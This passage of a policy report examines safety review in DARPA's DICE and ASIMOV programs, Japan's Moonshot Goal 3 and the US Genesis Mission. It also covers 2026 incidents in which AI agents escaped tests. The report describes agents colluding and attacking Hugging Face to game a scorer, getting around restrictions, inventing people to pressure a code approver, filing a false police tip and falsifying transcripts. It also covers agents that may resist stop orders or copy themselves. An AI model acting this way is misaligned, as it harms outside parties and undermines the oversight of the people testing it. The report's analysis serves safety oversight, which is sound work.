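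DARPA takes seriously the possibility that an agent will "go rogue" by developing instrumental goals (goals it pursues as a means to something else) that conflict with the mission. For example, an agent guarding a supply route might put its own survival ahead of an order to withdraw. DARPA wants agents to track one another's reputations and isolate any that misbehave, whether an enemy has taken them over or they have gone wrong on their own.

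In the tests, however, most rogue agents will be following instructions from the testers to behave as though they had failed, fallen under enemy control or gone rogue. The testers won't have to develop real methods of attack, and scoring will be easy because they will know exactly which agents the group should isolate. But these agents will only act out somebody's idea of a rogue agent. One that had really developed its own goal might behave perfectly until it had a good opportunity. DARPA also wants scenarios in which agents begin to collude without being told to, and these will probably be a better test.

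Some of Jha's evidence for the danger comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Over two weeks, researchers collected data on more than 100,000 agents. Some agents revealed their users' API keys, which work like passwords for online services. Jha concludes that a group of agents left alone will drift from its purpose. The data support this only weakly, because people seem to have influenced 54.8 percent of the active agents, and only 15.3 percent appeared to be acting on their own.

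DARPA's call doesn't provide for ELSI advisers or an outside review of ethics or safety. DARPA didn't add either in its July amendment, which updates the cybersecurity rules, or in its answers to more than 140 questions from applicants. Its template for the short first proposals has no section on ethics. Applicants must identify "major technical risks", which is even narrower than the Heilmeier question about risks.

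DARPA hasn't publicly committed to having anyone outside the program ask whether 100,000 self-organizing military agents are a good idea. People at DARPA may still have considered the wider effects. Its general terms for applicants also apply, and its ELSI advisers have usually worked in confidence with managers before a program's launch.

### What the DICE targets leave out

An agent can keep to its role and still be wrong. One measure DARPA suggests divides an agent's errors into bias, which is the same mistake every time, and variance, which is inconsistency:

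total error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance ÷ total error

Suppose two agents each have a total error of 100. One has a bias of 6 and a variance of 64, so its incoherence is 0.64. The other has a bias of 10 and no variance, so its incoherence is zero, even though it makes the same mistake every time. An agent that steadily pursued a goal of its own could also get an excellent score. DARPA recognizes that coherence differs from success and wants teams to measure alignment with the mission too, but it leaves the method to them.

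DARPA also hasn't set a target for how quickly a person can stop the agents or change their orders. That is a serious omission in a program that promises human control, because some of the other targets could make the agents harder to stop. A group that can carry on after losing a third of its agents can probably carry on after an officer switches off a third of them. Agents that learn to ignore suspicious messages might also ignore a genuine order to stop. Testers could measure how quickly the agents stop fairly easily, by sending a stop order at an unexpected moment and counting how many agents are still acting a minute later.

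In Phase 3, DARPA plans to let agents create other agents, and the provisional targets include nothing about limiting this. A rogue agent that could copy itself might raise the hostile share above one-third, even if the group started well below that.

The simulator also needs containment. The battle is simulated, but the agents are AI models running on real computers, and some agents in 2026 got out of their test environments. DARPA's security rules for DICE mainly protect government information and screen the people who work on the program. They are designed to keep intruders out, and a system that does so may still let an agent reach the internet.

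Another difficulty is the number of steps. DARPA expects "statistical guarantees", meaning that the group will behave acceptably with high probability, though not identically every time. If 100,000 agents each took 10,000 steps, they would take a billion steps, and a lapse in one step in a million would produce 1,000 lapses. Most might be harmless, and the other agents might catch the rest, but a reassuring guarantee for a single agent could still give a commander little information about the whole group.

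### Measuring ethics without building the system

ASIMOV, DARPA's program on the ethics of autonomous weapons, pays teams to develop a way to measure such systems and doesn't build any. Its call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), starts from the Pentagon's five principles that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

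A funded team breaks each principle down into things a computer can observe, such as whether a weapon can break off an attack or choose a different target. It then creates simulated scenes of increasing ethical difficulty and runs existing algorithms through them. The tests produce a score for each principle, on scales like those engineers use to judge whether a new technology is ready for use.

DARPA judges the measuring method against three targets and uses the results to decide whether to give a team more money. "Coverage" is the share of situations the method can assess. If it can assess 800 out of 1,000, its coverage is 80 percent, the Phase 1 target. "Repeatability" is how often it gives the right score when small details change. If 30 of 50 similar cases get the same score, repeatability is 60 percent, below the Phase 1 target of 68 percent. Both targets rise to 95 percent in Phase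 2. "Compactness" measures how much the method reduces the information it needs. A method that cuts its inputs from 100 to 40 without losing much accuracy scores 2.5.

A bad method could do well on these targets. If it gave every weapon full marks in every situation, it would always produce a score and never change it, so by DARPA's own examples it could reach 100 percent on both coverage and repeatability. Small changes in a situation can also matter a great deal ethically, and the score should change if, for example, a child walks into the scene. DARPA's formal definition of repeatability refers to the "correct" level, but somebody has to decide which level is correct.

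In ASIMOV, a government team independent of the funded teams tests their methods, and an ELSI group under a separate contract reviews the ethical performance of the algorithms in each round. The funded teams must support regular meetings with the ELSI group. Oddly, DARPA planned more ethical advice for ASIMOV, which builds no autonomous systems, than it has announced for DICE, which does.

The two programs may also be hard to combine. ASIMOV's method needs "test ports", points where an evaluator can see how an algorithm reached its decision as well as what it decided. But the DICE teams have to support closed commercial models whose internal workings are hidden. To use ASIMOV's scores on such agents, a military would have to insist on access when it bought them.

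DARPA announced seven ASIMOV contracts in December 2024. One went to the University of New South Wales, which works with Arizona State University, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025). T. J. Klausutis, the program's manager, said in DARPA's announcement that "we don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". The program was due to last 24 months, so the teams should be near the end of their work. DARPA has promised to make the tools public, and outsiders will need them to judge whether the scores are meaningful.

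DARPA's In the Moment program, begun in 2022, takes a more modest approach to the same problem. It studies medical triage, the choice of which casualties to treat first, where experienced doctors often disagree and there may be no right answer. Researchers try to match an algorithm to the way a trusted person decides, rather than score its decisions against general principles. They then ask whether medical professionals would be willing to delegate decisions to it. This avoids settling what is ethical, but people can trust a system that isn't trustworthy.

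### Who keeps the score

Safety targets give engineers a stronger incentive than advice does. The URSA engineers could ignore their advisers, but a DICE team that can't keep its agents in their roles is likely to lose contests and then its funding. The team therefore spends time on safety and assigns some of its best engineers to it. The manager can also use measurements to settle some questions that would otherwise be a matter of opinion, such as whether this year's agents resist manipulation better than last year's.

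Teams that need a good score to get more funding will try to raise the score. They may fix the weaknesses that the simulator exposes and neglect the others, even if they don't intend to cheat. DICE's separate testers and hidden scenarios reduce this problem but don't remove it, because the teams will have spent almost three years learning what the testers tend to ask.

The winning score in a contest also tends to overstate how safe the system is. Suppose that ten equally good teams each keep control of their agents in 90 percent of missions, and each runs 30 test missions. The best score will average about 97 percent by luck alone. If DARPA quoted that score as the system's safety record, it would understate the failure rate by a factor of about four. It could get a more accurate figure by testing the winner again on new scenarios.

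Tests may miss rare failures. A system that loses control in one mission out of 100 has a 74 percent chance of completing 30 test missions without doing so. That would be good enough if a failure caused only a small inconvenience, but it isn't good enough for an armed force. Running more simulated missions also can't rule out a failure that the simulator can't represent.

Another problem is that the playoffs rank teams against each other, so the best of several unsafe systems would still come first. DARPA acknowledges that tight control can make agents less inventive, and it expects less inventive agents to succeed in fewer missions. A team that loosens its controls may therefore win more often, as long as its agents don't misbehave badly enough to lose. How much this matters depends on how the testers weigh control against winning, and DARPA has left them to propose the scoring.

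It would help if the testers set a minimum standard before the playoffs for how often agents may leave their roles and how quickly they must obey a stop order. They could then exclude any team that falls short, however many missions it wins. DARPA would have to be willing to end the program if every team failed. The manager who proposed DICE shouldn't be the only person who can waive the standard.

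Even good targets can't replace someone who is free to question the mission. The testers can check whether 100,000 agents follow their orders, but it isn't their job to ask who will give the orders, what happens when an enemy copies the published code, or whether a war at machine speed would leave anyone time to stop it. DARPA expects teams to publish most of the research and the testers to release the simulator, so the question of copying will arise well before the final contest. Work isn't due to start until February 2027, which leaves time to add an ELSI group like ASIMOV's and have it report to someone other than the program's manager.

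## Safety review in Japan's Moonshot program and the US Genesis Mission

DARPA plans to measure whether DICE's agents stay under control, but officials in two larger national programs have focused on other things. Japan's government once planned to judge its AI robots partly by how comfortable people felt with them, and the US Department of Energy mainly controls who can use the Genesis Mission's AI. Both comfort and access are worth checking, but a machine could pass either check and still hurt someone.

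### Japan drops its comfort target

Goal 3 of Japan's Moonshot program is to have robots that learn and act on their own alongside people by 2050. In *Moonshot Goal 3*, the Cabinet Office describes three kinds. The first would be companions at least as physically able as a human. The second would look for new scientific principles by thinking and experimenting, and the third would make their own judgments in places where people can hardly work.

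The government also set targets for 2030. The best known was to develop robots that over 90 percent of people would feel comfortable with under certain conditions. Another was to develop robots that could operate unattended in specific circumstances under human supervision.

In December 2025 the government kept the goal but changed these interim targets. By 2030 researchers must now build a prototype humanoid robot that can complete a series of tasks in a particular place, with human assistance, and is good enough to attract private investors. They must also lay the foundations for robots that can adapt to any situation. The government's science council explained in a draft of its evaluation that efforts to put generative AI into humanoid robots had sped up, mainly in the United States and China. Robohub's *Robotics roadmaps from around the world* mentions the change but still lists the 90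 percent figure.

The 2050 target still includes comfort, but without a number. The 2030 targets also no longer include the word "supervision". This may be only a change in wording, but a person who supervises a robot can stop it, and one who only assists it might not be able to.

### Who can change or end a project

The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (CSTI) sets the goals, and the education and science ministry turns Goal 3 into a research plan. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a public funder, then appoints a program director, who does much of what a program manager does at DARPA. The director helps select the projects, divides the money and can recommend ending work that isn't succeeding. A "project manager" leads each project and picks the teams it funds.

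JST's *Moonshot Research and Development Project Manager Application Guidelines* (2025) normally give a new project manager two months to turn the winning proposal into a detailed plan. The plan must include milestones that evaluators can measure, and the manager must write it "considering ELSI" (ethical, legal and social issues). Work can't begin until the director accepts the plan, so the director can demand a safer design while it is still easy to change. But "considering ELSI" is so vague that a manager might satisfy it with a cautious paragraph.

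Under the guidelines for the Moonshot program's health goals, outside experts evaluate the work in the third, fifth, eighth and tenth years, and the funder evaluates it in the other years. These guidelines accompany CSTI's *The basic approach for the Moonshot Research and Development Program* (2018), and Goal 3 follows a parallel version. After any evaluation, the funder can speed up, slow down, change or end a project. In the fifth year, the government decides whether the whole goal should continue.

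Goal 3 made good technical progress. In April 2025, its leaders expected to meet all of that year's milestones, according to Japan's Cabinet Office (2025). One team had shown on a simulated lunar surface that its robots could change shape to install solar panels.

The health guidelines give evaluators ten criteria for a program and eleven for a project. They include progress, boldness, links with industry and dialogue with the public, but neither safety nor ELSI. The funder can add more detailed criteria, so evaluators may still ask about safety. The funder must also make ELSI specialists available to a project, but only "if the [program director] deems it necessary, and if the [project manager] requires it".

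### The October 2025 call

Yasuo Kuniyoshi, an AI and robotics researcher at the University of Tokyo, took over as program director of Moonshot Goal 3 in December 2025. His *Moonshot Goal3 PD's policy*, from October 2025, sets out the terms for new projects. It requires work on ethical, legal and social issues (ELSI) in "integrated research", the largest category, in which a project develops both a robot's intelligence and its body and can receive up to 3 billion yen. It states no such requirement for "specialized research", worth up to 1 billion yen, or for small "elemental" projects, worth up to 100 million yen.

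JST later selected 14 projects. If it kept to the numbers in the call, at most three are integrated and therefore subject to the ELSI condition. Those projects could still receive 56 to 70 percent of the money, assuming every project gets its maximum. A team developing only a robot's hands would not have to meet the condition, even though the hands are the parts most likely to touch a patient.

JST is much stricter about other matters. It would disqualify applicants who did not complete a course on research integrity, according to its *Announcing Call for Proposals for Project Managers under Moonshot Goal 3* (2025). Kuniyoshi also required anyone who planned to work with a foreign institution to address security in the proposal.

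Some of the new teams are working on safety anyway because it is their research topic. JST's *Moonshot Goal 3* describes a project by Kenjiro Tadakuma of the University of Osaka to build hands and arms that are less likely to exert dangerous force even if the control software fails. Another team is designing a humanoid with wheeled feet for sidewalks. The team will study how the robot behaves when it passes people and use the results in its ELSI work.

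### What the ELSI study group found

During its first five years, Goal 3 had a study group on ethical, legal and social issues (ELSI), led by an adviser to the program. Outside experts discussed eight projects with the researchers in 2024 and 2025. Their conclusions appear in JST's *目標３ ELSI 論点整理* (2025), a Japanese-language summary of the issues.

The group discussed at length who should be responsible when a robot causes an accident. It expected the robots of 2030 to act on their own only within set limits of place, time and choice, but thought those of 2050 might make decisions in open surroundings. Even then, the group would generally hold people responsible, because people would have given the robot its goal and decided how much freedom it had. It doubted that robots would ever truly choose their own goals, but noted that any that did might threaten human survival.

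Some lawyers have suggested making robots legal persons. The group warned that a malicious owner could then escape liability by shifting it to the robot. It also saw a limited use for the idea when a public self-driving vehicle has no clear operator. Holding the vehicle itself liable could get compensation to victims sooner, while the companies involved were still arguing over who was at fault.

A robot may also obey the law too literally. If every human driver goes slightly over the speed limit, a self-driving car that keeps to it could cause a traffic jam or a collision. Programmers could let robots bend rules, but that would make the robots harder to predict. Legislators could instead write every exception into law, which would take an enormous effort. The group's third option was to write separate rules for robots and require people to make allowances for the machines.

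The group also found a possible conflict with European law. The EU's AI Act restricts systems that infer people's emotions at work or in schools. The group thought the Act would probably forbid a robot from looking for unhappy employees and offering them advice. This complicates Goal 3, since Kuniyoshi wants robots to "empathize with human values and emotions".

For two projects on lunar robots, the group considered what would happen if a robot damaged equipment that astronauts needed to survive. Under current space law, compensation for damage on the Moon depends on who was at fault. A robot built there partly from lunar material might not count as a "space object" under the liability rules.

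Perhaps the group's most useful warning is that robots may reduce the total number of accidents while shifting the remaining ones onto a minority. For example, if robots cut injuries in care homes from 100 a year to 60, an evaluator who looked only at the total would call this a success, even if injuries to residents with dementia had risen from 20 to 40.

The group said much less about misuse, covering it in two short paragraphs. It accepted that nobody can prevent all misuse and wanted researchers to discuss it while they develop the technology. That is sound advice, but a robot that can do almost any human job could be as useful to an army or a burglar as to a nurse, so the researchers needed more specific guidance.

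A new project would have to follow one of the group's recommendations only if JST or the director made it part of the project's plan or contract. The group wrote that it aimed to sort out the issues, not to produce detailed guidelines. The group finished its work in November 2025, the last month of the program's first five years, and JST now lists all eight projects as past projects.

The findings could reach the new projects through Kaori Karasawa, who runs JST's separate program of ELSI research (JST, 2025) and is one of the advisers who help Kuniyoshi assess plans and progress. She could ask each team which of the group's issues apply to its robot and what it will do about them. JST expects to evaluate the projects between April and September 2028, so there is time to turn the answers into milestones.

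### The Genesis Mission's controls

President Trump's order of November 2025 created a shared platform on which scientists can use government data, supercomputers, AI models and agents. The text in the Federal Register contains several controls on it:

- The platform must meet the government's rules on classified information, supply-chain security and cybersecurity.
- The energy secretary must have a plan for adding outside datasets that includes cybersecurity measures in proportion to the risk.
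- Outside partners must follow "uniform and stringent" rules on access to data, and comply with privacy and export-control law.
- The secretary must set up procedures to vet and authorize everyone who wants to use the mission's resources.

These controls are meant to keep out spies, thieves and other unauthorized people. The president did not ask for a review of what authorized users might do with the results or of how the AI agents behave. He also did not order a study of the worst that Genesis could do, similar to the Manhattan Project physicists' check on whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

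The president came closest to requiring a safety review of the Genesis Mission in his instructions on robotic laboratories. He gave the energy secretary 240 days to review federal laboratories where AI could direct the experiments, including the "technical and operational standards needed", which could well cover safety. The review was due on July 22, 2026, the day the department announced its first 278 projects, so the department chose those projects before the deadline.

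The president also ordered a policy on who owns inventions from AI-directed experiments, but not on who is responsible if such an experiment goes wrong. The secretary's annual report to the president must cover six subjects, including computing, scientific results and commercial partnerships. It does not have to cover accidents or misuse, although the secretary may include them.

### From 278 projects to "Super Intelligence"

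Universities lead 168 of the first 278 projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. The largest project is a three-year, $60 million effort to use AI to build and run nuclear facilities faster, more safely and more cheaply. The Department of Energy promised the teams access to the mission's platform, including software for building AI agents.

In October the department announced 18 more awards for what it calls "Super Intelligence" in science, and put the first-year total at 297 projects. These projects apply AI to particular scientific tasks, although the name suggests a machine that is better than people at everything.

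These projects raise quite different concerns. The University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold to train AI that can help engineer crops and microbes. Someone might misuse such a model to design a harmful microbe. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory leads a project to run particle accelerators autonomously, and the main worry is that a bad command could damage the machine. A third team, at the University of California Irvine, is building AI agents to help map, stimulate and manage deep underground reservoirs for geothermal energy. Engineers have set off earthquakes by pumping water into deep rock, so the agents' recommendations could affect the safety of people who live above such a reservoir.

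Vetting the scientists would do little to prevent the accelerator problem or the earthquakes, because a well-meaning, authorized user could cause either. It would help more with the microbe, but only until somebody published or copied the model.

### What is required and what isn't known

The department must follow the controls in the president's order. It must also follow the government's biosafety rules, including the 2026 policy that followed Executive Order 14292, when Genesis funds biology they cover. But the 2026 policy does not cover most purely computational work, so a dangerous experiment would be easier to catch under it than a dangerous model.

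Some promising safety measures appear only as design aims. According to Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026), the Department of Energy wants AI that plans and steers experiments at nuclear security facilities to have "transparent approval gates" and audit logs. For nuclear reactors, it wants people to stay involved in the AI's work while the AI helps at least double the speed of projects and cut operating costs by more than half. These measures are not conditions on all 297 projects, and a reviewer couldn't cite them to stop a team that left them out.

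The department also wants AI to "automate safety analyses and documentation" in its nuclear work. This could spare safety staff a lot of paperwork. But if one AI system writes both the plan for a job and the analysis of its dangers, the same mistake may appear in both. The department proposes to test the AI's output, and starting from the original data instead of the AI's summary would help testers catch such mistakes.

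It is harder to find out what the department requires of a particular team. The department mentions merit review in its announcements, but no separate review of misuse, autonomous laboratory work or agent behavior. This is weak evidence about whether it requires such reviews, because press releases rarely list contract terms and the department negotiates with each team after selecting it. The department could settle the question by publishing its standard safety terms, which would not reveal anything secret about a project.

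### Speed and misuse review

The Department of Energy argues for speed on the grounds that delay also harms people. It aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science in ten years, or about 7 percent growth a year, and some of that gain would come as cheaper energy and better medicine. Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs Genesis, wants science to move "at the speed of imagination". The president added that the United States is in a race for dominance in AI.

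Gil is also under pressure to show results, which gives him reason to avoid anything that makes the mission look slow. In an interview, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), he disputed reports that his office was diverting money from other research to Genesis.

Soon after the order, Bahrad Sokhansanj and Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a group that studies law and AI, argued for updating the rules on misuse. They said AI and automated laboratories can make it easier to alter dangerous germs, so faster research increases the need for clear rules. They saw Genesis as a good opportunity for the government to learn how to oversee this kind of science, and they didn't want to slow the program down.

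They also noted that the order did not specify who could use the platform or how the government would vet users. Their concern extended beyond biology to fields such as nuclear science and advanced materials. Congress had already given the department $150 million for AI work, they added, including the creation of "self-improving" models. A reviewer would want to examine such models more than once.

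The government has since met part of their request with its new policy on dangerous biology, but it has no equally general policy on misuse for the other fields they named.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because most Genesis projects probably need little review. If 30 of the 297 projects each waited three months for specialist review, and every project lasted a year, the delays would take up 90 of 3,564 months of work, or about 2.5 percent. That seems reasonable if the reviews catch even one serious danger. The department's argument would be much stronger against a rule that made all 297 teams wait, or against a review with no deadline.

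### Comfort, security and safety

Researchers can use a survey to measure how comfortable people feel with a machine, and this comfort matters because a frightened patient may refuse help. The ELSI study group expects Japan to have about 120 million people in 2030, so the government could meet its 90 percent target even if 12 million people were uncomfortable. If they were all over 65, they would make up about a third of that age group, which is the one most likely to need a robot's care.

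People can also be comfortable with something they should question. In *Exploring Human and AI Robot "Symbiosis" from an "Infrastructure" Perspective*, Shimizu (2025) studied a Goal 3 project whose researchers imagined robots as an invisible part of daily life that would monitor people's bodies and influence their behavior. He found that constant monitoring conflicts with the usual ways of asking for consent. If people stop noticing a system, they will probably stop complaining about it, so its comfort score may rise even as they lose control over it.

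Necessity can have a similar effect. The study group suggested that by 2050 Japan may be so short of workers that it has no choice but to accept robots. Researchers surveying users would then have to distinguish people who like their robot from those who accept it because they have nobody else to help them.

The Genesis order is strongest on security, which means keeping a system, its data and its results away from people who shouldn't have them. Security reduces some kinds of misuse, and a robot that strangers can take over is not safe. But passwords and background checks can't prevent an AI agent with permission to use the platform from misunderstanding its instructions.

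Safety concerns any harm a system does, even if its users are honest and like it. Like DICE's test missions, a trial can easily miss rare harm. If a robot seriously injured someone once in 100,000 times it helped a person dress, a trial of 1,000 dressings would almost certainly pass without a serious injury, and participants might well report feeling comfortable. If 100,000 such robots each dressed one person a day, they would cause about one serious injury a day.

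Kuniyoshi's call for proposals uses dressing a person as its example of a task for 2030. The robot has to fetch the clothes, unbutton them, help the person into them and do up the buttons. It should still succeed if the clothes are in the wrong place, a sleeve is inside out or a button comes undone. Kuniyoshi expects the robot to interact appropriately with the person, but his examples of disturbances don't include the person changing their mind.

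A robot trained to finish a task despite disturbances might treat a person's arm pulling away as an obstacle to overcome. DICE has the same problem, because agents that are good at continuing through disruption may be hard to stop. Kuniyoshi lets teams choose their own tasks and tests, so he could ask each team whose robot touches people to add a stopping trial. The person would say "stop" with an arm halfway through a sleeve, and the robot would pass only if it let go.

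## How experiments with autonomous AI differ from earlier cases

A dressing robot that fails to release a sleeve can hurt only the person it is dressing, but an AI agent with internet access can reach strangers anywhere in the world. Several agents did so during testing in 2026.

Reviewers of earlier technologies usually knew where an experiment would take place. SPICE had an airfield, Insect Allies had greenhouses, and ARIA's ice experiments cover a known area of sea. Reviewers could therefore identify the people nearby and ask for their views. A test of an AI agent looks like laboratory work because it runs on a computer, but a single open network connection turns it into a field trial with no fixed site.

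### Harm can begin during testing

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a set of hacking problems, some of which turned out to be impossible. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research work in its offices for six days.

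The agents already had a way to produce the right answers without solving the problems. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to also check how they had obtained each answer. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check.

The attack on Hugging Face began on July 11, and the company disclosed it on July 16. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to find out whether the attack had affected its data. An alarm went off inside OpenAI on July 19, and on July 20 OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

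A publicly funded test went wrong in the same month. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable AI models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. To measure the most the models could do, it left the internet connection open and switched off the developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alarm on July 28, three days after the behavior started.

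Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases involving the company's Claude models, some of them on websites run by US government agencies. In some cases, Claude got around restrictions to reach data it had no permission to use, and in others it submitted forms it shouldn't have. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was told to make up tasks on random web pages and carry them out. It submitted an invented sighting through a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. Its instructions prohibited "anything destructive" but didn't rule out submitting forms.

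According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), the police system then marked the tip as spam, and nobody read it. Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on September 28 and told the police on October 7, 81 days after Claude sent it. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring works.

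Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models got into outsiders' systems during hacking tests. One happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not discover it until August.

| Incident in 2026 | Agents acted | Testers noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | July 11 | July 19 | 8 days |
| AISI's hacking exercise | July 25 | July 28 | 3 days |
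| False tip to Philadelphia police | July 18 | September 28 | 72 days |
| Oldest of Anthropic's four hacking incidents | January | August | About 7 months |

In those four hacking tests, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. A reviewer who read only the plan would have approved the tests believing they were offline. Reviewers of AI experiments therefore also have to check the test environment, by trying to get out of it before the first run. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that a single outside partner had built all four tests. A funder's conditions would therefore have to bind subcontractors as well.

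The damage so far seems small. Anthropic calls the impact of its October cases minimal, and AISI warns that its agents worked under unusually permissive conditions. But an unreleased prototype led the attack on Hugging Face, so a safety review done just before release would have come too late to prevent it.

### Nobody can recall copied weights

A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, and within hours the company disabled both for every customer, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*.

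A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer withdraw the model, because anyone who downloads the weights can alter them and pass them on. Suppose that 10,000 people download a model before its developer discovers a serious danger. If 99.9 percent of them delete it, ten people still have copies, and any of them can share it again. Theft of secret weights creates the same problem.

The dual-use biology papers of 2012 raised a similar difficulty, since nobody could take back a published method. But a reader of those papers still needed a laboratory and years of training to use them. Someone with a copy of a model needs only enough computing power, which is expensive for the largest models but can be rented. People also keep finding better ways to use a model after its release, so a reviewer has to judge abilities that nobody has seen yet.

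Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers look for faults, and it means users don't depend on one company's prices or goodwill. A funder could get some of these benefits by letting selected researchers use a copy on computers the funded team controls before the weights are published. If the researchers find a problem, the team can still shut the model down.

### The system can change during the award

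AI models can change considerably during a project, whereas an Arctic pump works much the same way throughout. The models improved so quickly that ARIA redirected its largest Safeguarded AI award before the work had started.

AISI's exercise shows how a safety judgment can become outdated as models improve. AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it didn't revisit this quickly enough. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its Mythos 5 model went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs (21 percent), while the other six models did so in one of their 79 (about 1 percent). The runs weren't fully independent, because some agents found and used what earlier ones had left behind, and some had faulty instructions. Even so, open internet access was much riskier with Mythos 5 than with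 the other six models.

A funded team can easily make that kind of switch. If it rents a model from a company, it may need to change only one line of its software to use a newer model, and the project plan that the reviewers approved will still look accurate.

Yearly reviews may be too slow for experiments with autonomous AI. Suppose the length of job an agent can finish by itself doubles every six months. It would quadruple between yearly reviews, and if it started at one hour, it would reach 64 hours by the end of a three-year award like DICE's. It makes more sense to require a new review whenever the team changes the model or gives the agent a new tool.

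### Public money covers only part of the field

The US government owned the first atomic bombs and ran the space shuttle, so its rules covered nearly all the dangerous work. Companies now build the most capable AI models, and a public program often has to rent access to them. Even AISI gets access to advanced models through voluntary agreements with the companies, Shepparton News reports. Conditions on a public award would not have applied to the tests in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

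A general law could cover the companies too, but the European Union's AI Act exempts some research, and lawyers disagree about how much. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development on an AI system or model before it goes on the market or into service, though testing "in real world conditions" is not exempt. A separate clause exempts systems and models developed and used only for scientific research.

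Suppose a company is testing an unreleased agent, and the agent breaks into somebody else's computers. Some lawyers would say the AI Act doesn't apply because this was testing before release, so the victim has to rely on other laws, such as those against hacking. Others could answer that the test lost its exemption once the agent was acting on real systems.

The company could reply that the agent's escape was not real-world testing, because nobody intended the agent to get out. The Act defines such testing as a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. But it would be strange if a company that let an agent out by accident had fewer duties than one that planned a careful public trial. The Act also requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to reduce serious risks that come from *developing* them, and that duty would mean very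 little if all development were exempt.

The argument applies to public funders as well as companies. If a team builds an agent purely for research, the Act may not cover it, and the award's terms may then be the main AI safety rules the team has to follow.

### Experts disagree about proposals

The physicists at Los Alamos could divide one rate by another and check whether the result was above 1. Reviewers of an AI proposal have no equation like that, so they rely more on judgment, and even capable reviewers often disagree.

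In *TASTE* (August 2026), Hasan Baig, Hailey Joren and Joe Benton tested how well AI models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. They used 92 pairs in which experts had labeled the better proposal. The best model matched the experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans.

Random guessing would match 50 percent of the labels, so people do only a little better than halfway between guessing and perfect agreement. The best model's result is weaker still. Guessing would match at least 55 of the 92 labels about 4 percent of the time, and because the study tested several models, one of them could have reached that score partly by luck. This evidence is too weak to justify a funder giving the job to an AI reviewer. But *TASTE* tested judgments about which research is better, and experts may agree more easily about which of two experiments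 is more dangerous.

Adding reviewers should help, up to a point. If each of three reviewers is right 77 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right about 87 percent of the time. With five reviewers the figure is 92 percent.

In AI, though, reviewers' mistakes are probably related. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that they fell into two groups. One saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people may be unable to control. Five reviewers from the same group could easily miss the same problem. Only 21 percent of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown. A funder that picks reviewers only for their technical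 reputation may therefore get a panel that has never considered one of the main worries about autonomous agents.

### What AI makes easier to review

AI developers and evaluators have been able to check past runs more thoroughly than any earlier program in this history could check its own past. The Columbia accident investigators had to work largely from wreckage, while METR had about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done, including their written reasoning about their next step. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records of past runs. A first automatic scan selected 9.2 million for an AI model to examine, and the search found no further incidents as serious as the four Anthropic already knew about.

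The records aren't perfect. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. Three people had far too much text to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Records also help only if someone checks them in time. The false murder tip was in Anthropic's logs from the day Claude sent it.

Researchers can also repeat an AI accident, which nobody could do with Challenger. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt AISI's exercise as a simulation and reran it. Mythos 5 often decided, for poor reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. But it also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. A reviewer who had only the original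 records might have accepted the model's excuse that it thought everything was simulated.

Government evaluators such as AISI could do some of this review for public funders. Their specialists test agents every week, and the evaluators don't need the project to succeed. An evaluator that could refuse a test would be a little like the independent technical authority that the Columbia investigators wanted for the shuttle. Access would be easier to secure than it is with private companies, because a funder can make it a condition of the award.

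AISI's own accident is an obvious objection, since it shows that evaluators also run dangerous experiments and need someone to check them. But AISI stopped its runs quickly, published an account and planned an outside review by METR, a better response than most of the agencies in this history managed.

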